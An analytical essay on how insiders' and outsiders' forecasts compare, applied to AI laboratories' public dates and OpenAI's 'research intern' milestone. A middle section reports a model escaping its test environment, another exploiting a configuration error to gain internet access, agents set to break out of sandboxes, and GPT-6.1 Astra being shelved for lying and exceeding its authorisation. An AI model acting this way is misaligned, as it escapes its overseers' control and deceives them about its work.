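Insiders and outsiders have rarely forecast the same AI event, but researchers in psychology, medicine and finance have compared the two groups on events with known outcomes. Insiders usually expected their own work to finish sooner, or succeed more often, than it did. Outsiders were often no more accurate, because they erred in the opposite direction. Insiders did worst in a comparison with a simple rule based on thousands of past cases, which was much more accurate.

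### Students and their theses

The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. A famous case is the Sydney Opera House, which planners in 1957 expected to open in 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. We can't tell from such cases what the planners believed, because promoters of large building projects sometimes quote low figures deliberately to win approval.

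Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, avoided that problem by studying students, who had nothing to sell. They asked 37 psychology students close to finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. Four still had not finished two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, a pace ratio of 61%. Each student also predicted a date assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

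Although the students predicted their finishing dates poorly, their predictions ranked them quite well by how long they would take. Those who expected to take longer generally did, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77.

In a second experiment, 104 students predicted when they would finish everyday tasks such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. On average they were 74% certain of meeting their dates for academic tasks, but they met 37% of them. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest, so the students probably believed their predictions. A later paper, *Backward planning*, describes the same bias across a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

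To find the cause, Buehler and colleagues had another group think aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the task, 7% about past experience, and 3% about things that might go wrong. When the students explained why an earlier project had run late, they tended to blame one-off circumstances.

Reminding people of their past projects did little to improve their forecasts. In a fourth experiment, students had one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour. Those who predicted unprompted expected to finish in 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. Those who first recalled how close to deadlines they usually finished were nearly as optimistic. The bias disappeared only among students who also had to work out when they would finish if the past repeated itself, and describe how that could happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. But their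 typical error was 1.9 days, about the same as the first group's 1.8, because fewer of their forecasts were too early but more were too late.

### When observers predict for someone else

The fifth experiment comes closest to comparing insiders' forecasts with outsiders'. Each of 123 new participants received a description of one student from the unprompted group in the fourth experiment, including the deadline and the student's own prediction. Some also saw the student's plans, some the student's record with earlier assignments, and some both.

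| | Students predicting their own work | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 5.5 days | 8.5 days |
| Actual time | 6.8 days | 6.8 days |
| Average error | 1.3 days too early | 1.7 days too late |
| Typical size of error | 1.8 days | 2.7 days |
| Mentioned the student's past record | 2% | 48% |

The observers' typical error was larger than the students', though the difference was not statistically significant. They were right to expect the students to finish later than predicted, but they added three days to the predictions when 1.3 would have been enough.

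The students' past record explains only a small part of the observers' caution. Observers who never saw it also predicted dates that were too late, and those who did see it predicted only slightly later ones. The students had reported that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but this time they finished earlier than that. Buehler and colleagues expect observers to predict dates that are too early when a task takes longer than the person's previous ones. Outside forecasters of AI also relied too heavily on the past when they gave too much weight to the slower trend from before 2024.

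### The inside view and the outside view

These two ways of forecasting are usually called the *inside view* and the *outside view*, names that Kahneman and Dan Lovallo gave them in 1993. A forecaster taking the inside view works out the steps of the project and adds up how long they should take. One taking the outside view looks at how long similar projects took.

Kahneman once joined a team that was writing a school course on decision-making. The members' estimates of how long they needed to finish ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's expert on curriculum design how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own estimate, which was as short as everyone else's. The team took eight years to finish.

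As the story shows, an insider can take the outside view if somebody asks the right question. Julian Schrittwieser, who works at Anthropic, took something close to the outside view when he extended METR's trend in time horizons. Outsiders also commonly take the inside view. *AI 2027* is an external forecast, but it relies largely on the inside view because it works out what would happen month by month.

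Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called *reference-class forecasting*. The forecaster chooses a class of comparable past projects, measures how far each one departed from its estimate, and uses the distribution of those errors to correct the new estimate. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and two colleagues published cost overruns for 258 transport projects. On average, rail projects cost 45% more than estimated, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more.

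The size of the correction depends on how much risk the planner will accept. Britain's Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004, basing the increases on past projects so that planners did not need to know what would go wrong. A rail planner who accepted a 50% chance of going over budget had to add 40% to the estimate, and one who accepted only a 20% chance had to add 57%.

*Planning Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends a simpler version of the same remedy, which is to ask how long similar projects took and ignore everything special about the current one. The essay limits this advice to cases where broadly similar projects exist.

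### Doctors forecasting their own trials

Clinical trials meet that condition better than almost any other research, because public registries record thousands of them with their planned dates and sizes. Jonathan Kimmelman's group at McGill University used one registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, to test forecasts by the researchers who lead trials (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022, *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*).

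Within about six months of each trial's registration, the researchers asked its leader for three probabilities: that the main result would be statistically significant in favour of the new treatment, that the trial would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would finish collecting its main data on time. Leaders of 740 trials replied. The researchers compared these forecasts with two simple rules. The first assigns every event a 50% chance, which always scores 0.25. The second assigns every trial the *base rate*, the share of comparable trials in which the event happened.

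| | Favourable main result | Full recruitment | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a known outcome | 104 | 281 | 536 |
| Average probability from the leaders | 60% | 79% | 72% |
| How often it happened | 43% | 43% | 13% |
| Base rate | 48% | 54% | 27% |
| Leaders' Brier score | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Base-rate rule's Brier score | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

(The rule's score for the main result follows from the percentages: 0.43 × 0.52² + 0.57 × 0.48² ≈ 0.25.)

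On timing, the leaders did about twice as badly as someone who answered 50% every time, and almost four times as badly as the base-rate rule. A third of them were at least 90% sure of finishing on time, and more than half were that sure about recruitment. Clinical researchers have long joked about overconfidence in recruitment. *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* cites Muench's Third Law, under which researchers should divide the number of patients they have been promised by ten or more.

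The trial leaders predicted scientific results better than timing. When one trial had a favourable result and another did not, their probabilities ranked the favourable one higher about 76% of the time. The figure for timing was 55%, barely better than chance. The leaders had real information about whether their treatments worked, but they lost the benefit of it by stating probabilities that were too extreme.

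The base-rate rule had an advantage over the leaders because its rates for recruitment and timing came from trials registered in the same years as the forecasts, so the leaders could not have looked them up. Older trials would probably have given similar figures, but nobody tested that. The rule was also too optimistic about timing, predicting 27% when the actual figure was 13%. This is probably in part because the base rate covered only trials that had already reported a completion date, which left out many late trials that were still running.

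Only 17% of the leaders replied, and they had no incentive to be accurate. Some may have felt obliged to sound confident about their own trials. Benjamin and colleagues also describe a study of neurology trials in which a trial's own researchers were no more optimistic about its treatment than independent experts were. A whole field may therefore share optimism about a treatment, while optimism about recruitment and dates is more common among the people running the project.

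### Employees betting on their own company

Companies have tried to correct their forecasts by letting employees bet on the outcomes in prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and its price is 60 cents, the price implies a 60% chance of the event.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) examines markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a basic materials company. The published version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) calls Koch "Firm X". Google opened its markets to all staff, and 1,465 people traded between 2005 and 2007. Ford had 902 traders in 2010, and Koch had 57, whom it hand-picked. The stakes were small. Google gave out about $10,000 in prizes each quarter, and Koch gave its best traders only publicity.

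| Company | Forecast | Company's expert | Market's mean squared error, compared with the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Weekly sales of six models | Professional sales forecaster | 26% lower |
| Google | Demand for products | Product managers, who set ranges | 27% lower |
| Koch | Economic statistics | Staff experts, who set ranges or thresholds | 8–9% lower |

The markets beat the experts in every comparison. The Google and Koch results are less impressive than they look, because those experts were only dividing the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges and may not have tried very hard. Ford relied on its forecaster to plan production, but the Ford comparison covers only 13 weeks, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The traders and experts were all insiders, so these results favour pooling many employees' opinions over asking one, but they don't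 show how outsiders would have done.

Traders in Google's prediction markets were too optimistic about the company, mainly about whether projects would finish on time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's estimates imply that projects given a 50% chance of meeting their deadline met it only about a quarter of the time, though this is a rough figure based on 38 markets. The bias on demand and product quality was small enough to be chance, and on outside news traders leaned slightly against Google. Koch's traders forecast almost nothing but outside events and showed no general optimism. Employees were thus most optimistic about the outcomes that they and their colleagues controlled.

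People working on a project, and their friends, were more likely than others to bet on its success. Cowgill and Zitzewitz could not tell whether they were overconfident or trying to impress management. Some of the optimism came from mood. When Google's share price rose 2%, bets on good outcomes were priced 3–4 percentage points higher, and the effect faded within a couple of days. New employees were also unusually optimistic, especially about deadlines and demand. Google advised staff to set goals they would meet about 65% of the time, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that newcomers may have mistaken these goals for forecasts.

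The bias had disappeared by the end of the period. Traders with more experience and better past results bet against it, and unsuccessful traders tended to leave. Google settled its markets every quarter, so traders quickly found out when they were wrong.

Managers responded differently when internal prediction markets forecast problems. At Google, a senior executive told a company meeting that the markets had correctly forecast that the company would miss the same hiring goal six quarters in a row. He changed the plan, and the company met the goal that quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies whose senior managers shut down or limited internal markets after the markets forecast problems with projects. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes the record of corporate markets as mixed.

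### Managers against analysts

Company managers and outside analysts at banks and research firms have long forecast the same earnings figures for the same years, so their accuracy can be compared. Trueman's *A Theoretical Investigation into the Relative Accuracy of Management and Analyst Earnings Forecasts* starts from a common finding that managers' forecasts are at least as accurate as those analysts publish later. Trueman found this puzzling, because an analyst who has read the managers' forecast should know at least as much as the managers did.

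Hutton, Lee and Shu's *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (2012) compared managers' forecasts of their own companies' profits with forecasts by outside analysts. Analysts were more accurate when profits moved with the wider economy, for example with economic growth or energy costs. Managers were more accurate when profits depended on decisions that outsiders could not easily anticipate, such as how to deal with unusually large stocks of unsold goods, spare capacity or a loss. The two groups did about equally well on industry-wide trends, although analysts are supposed to specialize in them.

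However, *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports that managers' forecasts become more accurate relative to analysts' during downturns. It attributes this to managers being better able to judge how a downturn will affect their own company. This is compatible with the earlier finding if outsiders are better at predicting the economy and insiders are better at predicting how a recession, once it has begun, will affect their business.

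### What carries over to AI

Most of these comparisons concern work that people have done many times before. Benjamin and colleagues, for example, calculated their base rate for timing from 7,327 trials. Nobody has yet built powerful AI, so a forecaster has to take a base rate from other kinds of work.

The correction to a laboratory's forecast can depend on which past forecasts it is compared with. Suppose a laboratory says that a milestone will take 12 months. The thesis students took 1.64 times as long as they predicted, and by that ratio the milestone would take about 20 months. Based on Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code, as measured at Anthropic, it would take 28 to 36 months. Based on Schrittwieser's forecast of a full working day, which came true early at 50% success, it would take less than 12. The first comparison is based on 33 students doing something unlike AI research,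 and the other two are based on one forecast each. So the size of the correction can't be applied to a new forecast, and a laboratory can always argue that a critic has picked the wrong comparison.

Medicine has a similar divide between familiar and new work. *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials* describes forecasts in the late stages of drug development as fairly reliable, at least in aggregate, but notes limits to using experimental evidence to predict how patients will respond. An AI laboratory's position is more like late-stage drug development when it extends a method it has already used, and closer to predicting patient responses from experimental evidence when it needs a new method.

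People underestimated how long both a first thesis and household chores would take because they concentrated on their plans. Researchers at AI laboratories also have plans, so they probably name dates that are too early for their own projects too. But this tendency doesn't extend to everything they forecast. Google's staff were most optimistic about deadlines and much less so about demand. Similarly, Anthropic's leaders named too early a date for AI to write 90% of its code, but planned for too little growth in the first half of 2026.

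Outsiders would also still be cautious without a reference class. In the fifth experiment, one group of observers saw only a student's plans, without any past record, and still predicted 8.0 days against the student's 5.5. They thought more about what might go wrong. Without a record, however, they could not tell how much time to add, and their errors were no smaller than those of the observers who had one. Outside forecasters of powerful AI also lack a record of comparable cases. The average of the students' and these observers' predictions was 6.75 days, very close to the actual 6.8, but only because the two errors were about equal and opposite. Averaging would not have helped in METR's trial of coding tools, where the developers and the outside experts were all wrong in the same direction.

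Insiders may be better at ranking projects than at predicting when they will finish. Trial leaders had some idea which treatments would work, and students had a good idea of who would need longest. A laboratory's staff could similarly be right about which of two research projects is more promising but wrong about when either will finish. Outsiders can test this only if a laboratory publishes probabilities for several projects at once.

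Google's forecasters lost their bias by learning from frequent results. Staff at AI laboratories also get frequent results from training runs and product releases, so their forecasts of next quarter's work could improve in the same way. Their forecasts of when AGI will arrive cannot, because they will have no result to learn from until it does.

Even an unprecedented milestone includes some familiar work, such as building data centres and releasing software, and a reference class of similar past projects shows how long that work usually takes. This can show that a forecast date is too early, if the familiar work alone would normally take longer than the laboratory has allowed. A date that leaves enough time for the familiar work may still be too early, because the unfamiliar research may take any amount of time. The reference class for software is also going out of date quickly. If AI now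 writes most of a laboratory's code, projects that people coded by hand in 2020 are a poor guide to how long the next one will take.

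## What do laboratories know that outsiders do not, and what biases their public dates?

Staff at an AI laboratory use models that the public has not seen, know what the company will train next, and have measurements of its work that it may never publish. They also control how fast the work goes, and their employer can gain or lose money depending on what people believe about its progress. Any of these could make a laboratory's date differ from an outsider's, even if both reason equally well. The laboratory's date may also be too early despite its inside knowledge, just as students usually underestimate how long their own theses will take.

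### How far ahead insiders see

Laboratories rarely say when they first learned something. In a few recent cases, all at OpenAI, public dates give a rough estimate of how long the laboratory knew before outsiders did.

| What OpenAI knew | When it knew | When outsiders learned | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had restarted training after a security pause | 1 October 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 22 days |
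| An unreleased model had solved over 100 open mathematical problems | During less than a month of training | Later in September 2026 | Probably under a month |
| How capable GPT-6.1 Astra was | Late September 2026 at the latest | 17 November 2026, when its successor came out | At least seven weeks |
| How many experiments each researcher was running | From January 2025 | 6 September 2026 | Up to 20 months |

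The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives both dates for the restart. During those three weeks, anyone who knew about the pause could reasonably have believed that OpenAI's most advanced training was still stopped.

The mathematical results became public quickly, but with little detail. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, OpenAI announced them after less than a month of training. It did not list the problems until October, when it published 722 manuscripts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. It did not name or release the model or publish the prompts. Outsiders can therefore check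 the proofs but cannot try the model on problems of their own, which would be much more informative for a forecaster.

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and then shelved it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) says the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. The longest lead in the table is for the number of experiments per researcher, which OpenAI had counted since January 2025. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September 2026 that this number had reached a record.

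These cases suggest that insiders know what a new model can do roughly one to three months before the public can use it. The three-month figure allows for the partial results that staff see during training. The sample is small, and the usual lead could be shorter because safety problems delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. But the mathematics model still had no public release in October, so its lead was still growing.

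Insiders also see only their own company's models early. OpenAI's staff don't get early access to Anthropic's models, for example, but a forecast of when any company will reach a milestone depends on progress at both.

### What the lead is worth

Seeing results a few months early can greatly improve a forecast about the next year. In the AI Digest survey, forecasts for FrontierMath came much closer to the eventual result after OpenAI announced o3's score. Anyone at OpenAI who saw the score early could have made the better forecast before the public did.

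The same lead helps much less in forecasting a date several years away. Suppose the milestone is a system that can complete tasks that take a skilled person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, and that public systems can now complete 16-hour tasks. If the time horizon doubles every four months, public systems will need seven doublings, or 28 months, to reach the milestone. A laboratory whose unreleased model is three months ahead will reach it in 25 months. An outsider who knows the usual lead can subtract it from the public date. Three months also explains almost none of the gap between Anthropic's forecast of 2027 and the expert panel's forecast of 2050.

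Private evidence about the *rate* of progress matters more. If a laboratory's staff see that the horizon has started doubling every three months instead of four, their estimate for the same milestone falls from 28 months to 21. Outsiders cannot correct for this because they do not know the rate has changed.

After METR published its report from inside Anthropic in November, Kokotajlo's date for AI that could replace the best human AI researchers moved about a year earlier, and his co-authors' dates probably moved by more. This is the best evidence that private measurements can affect forecasts of distant milestones, although METR's estimate was very uncertain.

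A laboratory can misread its own data. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic admitted to investors that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration in its model development straight away and might fail to do so again. The developers in METR's coding trial misjudged their own speed even after doing the work.

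Companies also know how much computing power they have ordered, often years before it arrives. Anthropic published part of this information when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Outsiders can use those figures to estimate Anthropic's future training. They may have to wait for similar figures from OpenAI, which has put off its listing until 2027.

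### Dates that depend on the company's decisions

A laboratory can reach a milestone sooner by giving a project more staff and chips. It can also deny a project these resources, as happened to OpenAI's superalignment team, according to people who spoke to Fortune. A published date therefore partly reflects the company's priorities, and outsiders can rarely see how those change.

OpenAI also interrupted its work twice for safety reasons in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety in August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments,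 fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access.

The second pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That is about 2% of the 18 months between September 2026 and OpenAI's March 2028 goal for an automated AI researcher, so it would barely affect the date. However, the pause also covered internal inference, the company's own use of its models. A ban on internal use would slow an automated researcher working inside the company, which a delayed public release would not necessarily do.

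Longer or more frequent pauses could matter much more. Kahn quotes Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as expecting and hoping for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until the industry agrees on shared safety standards. Pachocki also expected progress to depend increasingly on how confident companies are that they can monitor their models. His essay appeared on the same day that OpenAI said in a post that it was making strong progress towards the March 2028 goal. Kahn mentions no allowance for these slowdowns in that date.

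GPT-6.1 Astra shows why "built" and "released" are different milestones. OpenAI had built the model by September and planned to release it in October, but held it back because it was not good enough at staying within the limits of its authorisation and at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers both that decision and the launch of the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned release. A forecast that OpenAI would release GPT-6.1 Astra by the end of October would have been wrong, even though the model had been built by then.

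The two probabilities are connected:

P(released by a date) = P(built by that date) × P(released by that date, if built by then)

Suppose a laboratory thinks it has a 60% chance of building a system by a given date, and a 70% chance of releasing it by then if it does. The chance of a release by that date is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. The laboratory could call the system likely by that date, while an outsider using the same estimates could call its release unlikely. This affects comparisons between Anthropic and the expert panel, because the panel's AGI must be sold commercially and Anthropic's definition of powerful AI does not require a release.

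Anthropic's progress also depends on its safety decisions. It told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether models are safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and create new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic could therefore become technically able to fully automate AI development and choose not to.

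In September Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down alone and wanted the whole industry to act. If so, any date Amodei gives for a research milestone depends partly on whether competitors and governments agree to slow down. His access to unreleased models gives him little help in predicting whether they will.

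### Reasons to name an early date

An early date can be worth money to a laboratory because investors discount distant profits. If they require a return of 20% a year, a profit expected in two years is worth about 4.3 times (1.2⁸) as much today as the same profit expected in ten. A company that persuades investors that its largest profits are close can therefore raise money at a higher valuation. An early date can also help it recruit researchers who want to be present for the breakthrough, and it makes the company's advice to governments sound more urgent.

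If fundraising shortened the dates, the shortest and firmest ones should appear near funding rounds. Some statements have coincided with fundraising. In January 2025, Amodei said AI might surpass people at almost everything within two to three years while Anthropic was negotiating a $2 billion investment at a $60 billion valuation, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'*. In September 2026, he warned about a swarm of agents about a month before Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares.

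Coincidences like these are weak evidence, because fast-growing AI companies raise money often. A company that raises money twice a year and spends three months on each round would make half of its statements during a round by chance. Amodei was also more cautious in January 2025 than a sales pitch needed to be. He said that he did not know whether it would be 2027 and that it could plausibly take longer. Anthropic published the firmer and earlier date in March. Its valuation then rose about sixteenfold, to $965 billion in May 2026, but Amodei's statement in June 2026 implied a later date, so investors did not seem to need the earlier one. Nobody appears to have tested properly whether fundraising affects the dates, by collecting every dated statement from several companies and comparing those made during funding rounds with the rest.

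The companies have also committed money on the assumption of rapid growth. Anthropic told investors that its revenue depends mostly on usage while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. A company that privately expected slow growth would be reckless to take on those fixed costs. But these commitments reflect expected demand for AI products, which could grow very fast without AGI, and investors would bear much of the loss if growth fell short.

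If a wish to influence policy biases laboratories' dates, they should give governments earlier or firmer dates than they give others. Anthropic's statements of March 2025 are mixed evidence for this. Its letter to the White House was more tentative about the near date than its public web page was, which counts against this motive. But the letter also gave January 2029 as a firm outer limit, so its overall message to officials was not uncertain.

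There seems to be no comparable evidence for the hiring motive. A researcher could look for it by comparing the dates in a company's recruitment material with the dates it uses for budgeting, but companies do not publish their budgeting dates.

An anonymous survey of staff would be a more general test. If leaders exaggerate for any of these reasons, employees should give later dates than the company does. The available testimony suggests this is the case at Anthropic, where Greenblatt knew of only two people who agreed with the official date in 2025. But leaders could also differ from their staff because they know more, or because unusually optimistic people start AI companies. The expert panel showed no clear differences between industry staff and other experts, though few of its members worked at the leading laboratories. Anthropic has already polled research staff about their productivity,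 so it could easily ask them for dates. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a survey.

### Reasons to name a late date, or none

Companies also have reasons to be cautious. If a company says its models have crossed one of its safety thresholds, it may have to add costly protections or delay a release. Visible progress can also attract regulators, help rivals and increase the company's legal exposure. Anthropic told investors it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

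Anthropic's prospectus shows pressures both to overstate and to understate the danger of AI. A company selling shares has a legal reason to list anything that could hurt investors, and Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic's risk section runs to 93 pages, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing. Alarming sentences in such a document are therefore weak evidence that the company expects dangerous AI soon. Yet Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company, even though its core business plan depends on AI helping to build its successors. Anthropic was less restrained about the market. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the company cited a forecast from the research firm IDC that AI would have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and suggested that this was probably too low.

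If companies understate their progress, outsiders who gain access should find more of it than the company has reported. METR's study at Anthropic comes closest to testing this. Anthropic says that none of its current models has been shown to cross its threshold for sharply accelerated progress, though it is still evaluating the data. METR's central estimate fell just short of that threshold. Anthropic's statement could reflect an honest judgment of a close case or a preference for the lower reading. However, Anthropic applied precautionary protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, which is evidence against a general habit of understatement.

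OpenAI's decision to shelve the release is a sign that it does not always exaggerate, because admitting that a new flagship model was unreliable was bad publicity for a company that would soon be raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation. OpenAI may still have gained from the decision if investors wanted proof that it could control its models. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each consideration mattered.

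### People with nothing to sell

Some people outside the laboratories give short dates. Half of the respondents to the AI Digest survey did so, and most had no obvious financial reason to. But they had chosen to answer a survey about AI, so they were probably more bullish than most people.

Former employees offer a better test, because leaving removes much of the pressure to support the employer's position. If that pressure had shaped someone's forecast, the date should move later after they leave, allowing for new evidence. Kokotajlo's dates have stayed short since he left OpenAI and have moved in both directions as the evidence changed, which is some evidence that he believed them. But he is now well known for forecasting rapid progress and would lose some of his reputation if it did not arrive. One person is also too small a sample, and nobody appears to have collected forecasts from a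 larger group before and after they left.

Sincere forecasts can still be biased by *selection*, when the way people join a group makes its members differ from everyone else. Suppose 20% of AI researchers expect AGI within five years, and they are four times as likely as the others to take a job at a leading laboratory. Of every 100 researchers, the 20 who expect it soon will supply as many recruits as the other 80, so half of the laboratory's recruits will expect AGI within five years, although nobody has lied or learned anything secret. The share will rise further if sceptics are more likely to leave.

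AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers in the AI Impacts data. This could be a selection effect, in which people who already expected AGI soon were more likely to work on it. But AGI researchers may also have known more, or working on AGI may have made them more optimistic. Even if selection explains the gap, their dates could be right, since some of them may have joined the field because they noticed good evidence earlier than their colleagues did.

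A survey could separate these explanations by asking job applicants when they expect each milestone, then asking them again a year later, including those who went elsewhere. If the recruits already gave earlier dates than the others when they applied, and the gap did not change, selection would explain it. If the gap grew after the recruits started work, they would have learned something inside or absorbed their colleagues' opinions. Researchers could tell which by checking the recruits' one-year forecasts against what happened, because only inside information would make those forecasts more accurate. No laboratory appears to have published such a survey.

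## Who decides that a milestone has been reached?

Before anyone can grade a forecast, someone must decide whether the milestone has been reached. When the milestone is a capability inside a laboratory, the laboratory has usually decided this itself, using its own data and definition. OpenAI's research intern milestone is the best documented case, because OpenAI named the goal eleven months before announcing success and described it several times in between.

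### OpenAI's research intern

Altman set the goal in a livestream in October 2025. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, he said "we think it is plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a legitimate AI researcher by March 2028. He also warned that OpenAI might totally fail. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that he said he was announcing the goal anyway because of the scale of the potential impact.

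On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the goal. Its most quoted evidence was that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that this measures runtime: agents ran for a total of 24.8 hours for every eight hours that a person worked, with many running at once and some launched by other agents. An agent that spent eight hours making no progress would still add a full workday to the total. OpenAI cautioned that research as a whole would probably speed up by less than such figures, but it later used the 3.1 figure again in *the work now within reach*, a post about what agents can do for businesses.

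The success rates are better evidence. OpenAI reported that they generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, measured by how long a task would take a person. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

Eight hours is one working day, and OpenAI's definition of the intern includes tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's text gives no success rate for tasks that long. In an update on 18 November, OpenAI reported how often agents succeeded without help:

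| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A month after OpenAI announced the intern, its agents still failed about two in three day-long tasks when they worked alone. They presumably did better with a person steering them, which the definition allows. Whether the milestone had been reached depends on what "can" means. If an agent finishes one three-day task in ten, it can carry out such tasks, and OpenAI's claim is true. But an employer who said an intern could do three-day tasks would normally mean the intern usually finished them. Progress has been slower by that stricter standard. Naam found that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far less from June to October than extensions of METR's trend predict.

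The rates also vary a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article on the update, also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could greatly affect the overall success rate. If a tenth of the delegated tasks were monitoring and the rest were writing serving code, the overall rate would be 0.1 × 79% + 0.9 × 25% ≈ 30%. If monitoring grew to four tenths, the rate would rise to 47%, even if the agents had not improved at either job.

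### From the goal to the grade

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) criticized OpenAI for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and publishing the assessment itself. Gear Live thought the figures were probably accurate, but objected that nobody outside OpenAI could check them and that the definition covered only well-defined tasks, directed by a person and lasting days, not months.

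OpenAI's earlier descriptions make it easier to judge how far the company moved the threshold. *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028* summarises the roadmap that Pachocki presented in October 2025. Heaven (2026) described the plan for MIT Technology Review in March 2026, in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*.

| Date | Description of the September 2026 milestone |
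|---|---|
| October 2025, Altman | An intern-level AI research assistant |
| October 2025, Pachocki | AI at the level of a research intern, which significantly speeds up researchers by using massive computing power |
| March 2026, Heaven | An "autonomous AI research intern" for tasks that would take a person a few days |
| September 2026, OpenAI | A system for well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

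The length of the tasks did not change after March, so OpenAI did not invent that part of the definition to fit the result. The change from "autonomous" to "under human direction" loosened the definition, although human interns work under direction too. The final definition does not include Pachocki's requirement that the system significantly speed up research, which was the hardest part to satisfy and the part outsiders cared about most.

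According to the Russian article, OpenAI runs an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the industry has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, but the two figures come from different versions of the index and overlapping periods, so the difference is at most a weak sign of acceleration.

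The most direct comparison with a human helper is a poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). The result is some evidence, even from such a small group. But the question was hypothetical, and the developers in METR's coding trial misjudged AI's effect on their work even after using it. OpenAI does not seem to have published a trial of its agents against actual interns, which would have been a natural test of a milestone named after them.

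OpenAI probably met the final wording of its definition, in the sense that its agents sometimes complete work of that length under supervision. Its published figures do not show that the agents do so reliably.

### An automated AI researcher by March 2028

The same difficulty already affects OpenAI's next goal, towards which it reported "strong progress". Pachocki's October 2025 roadmap described the March 2028 system as a fully automated researcher that would independently complete large research projects. In September 2026 OpenAI described its aim as an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. Kahn took the goal to mean a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. These descriptions can all fit one system, since a person can supervise an independent worker, but they could also fit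 systems developed several years apart.

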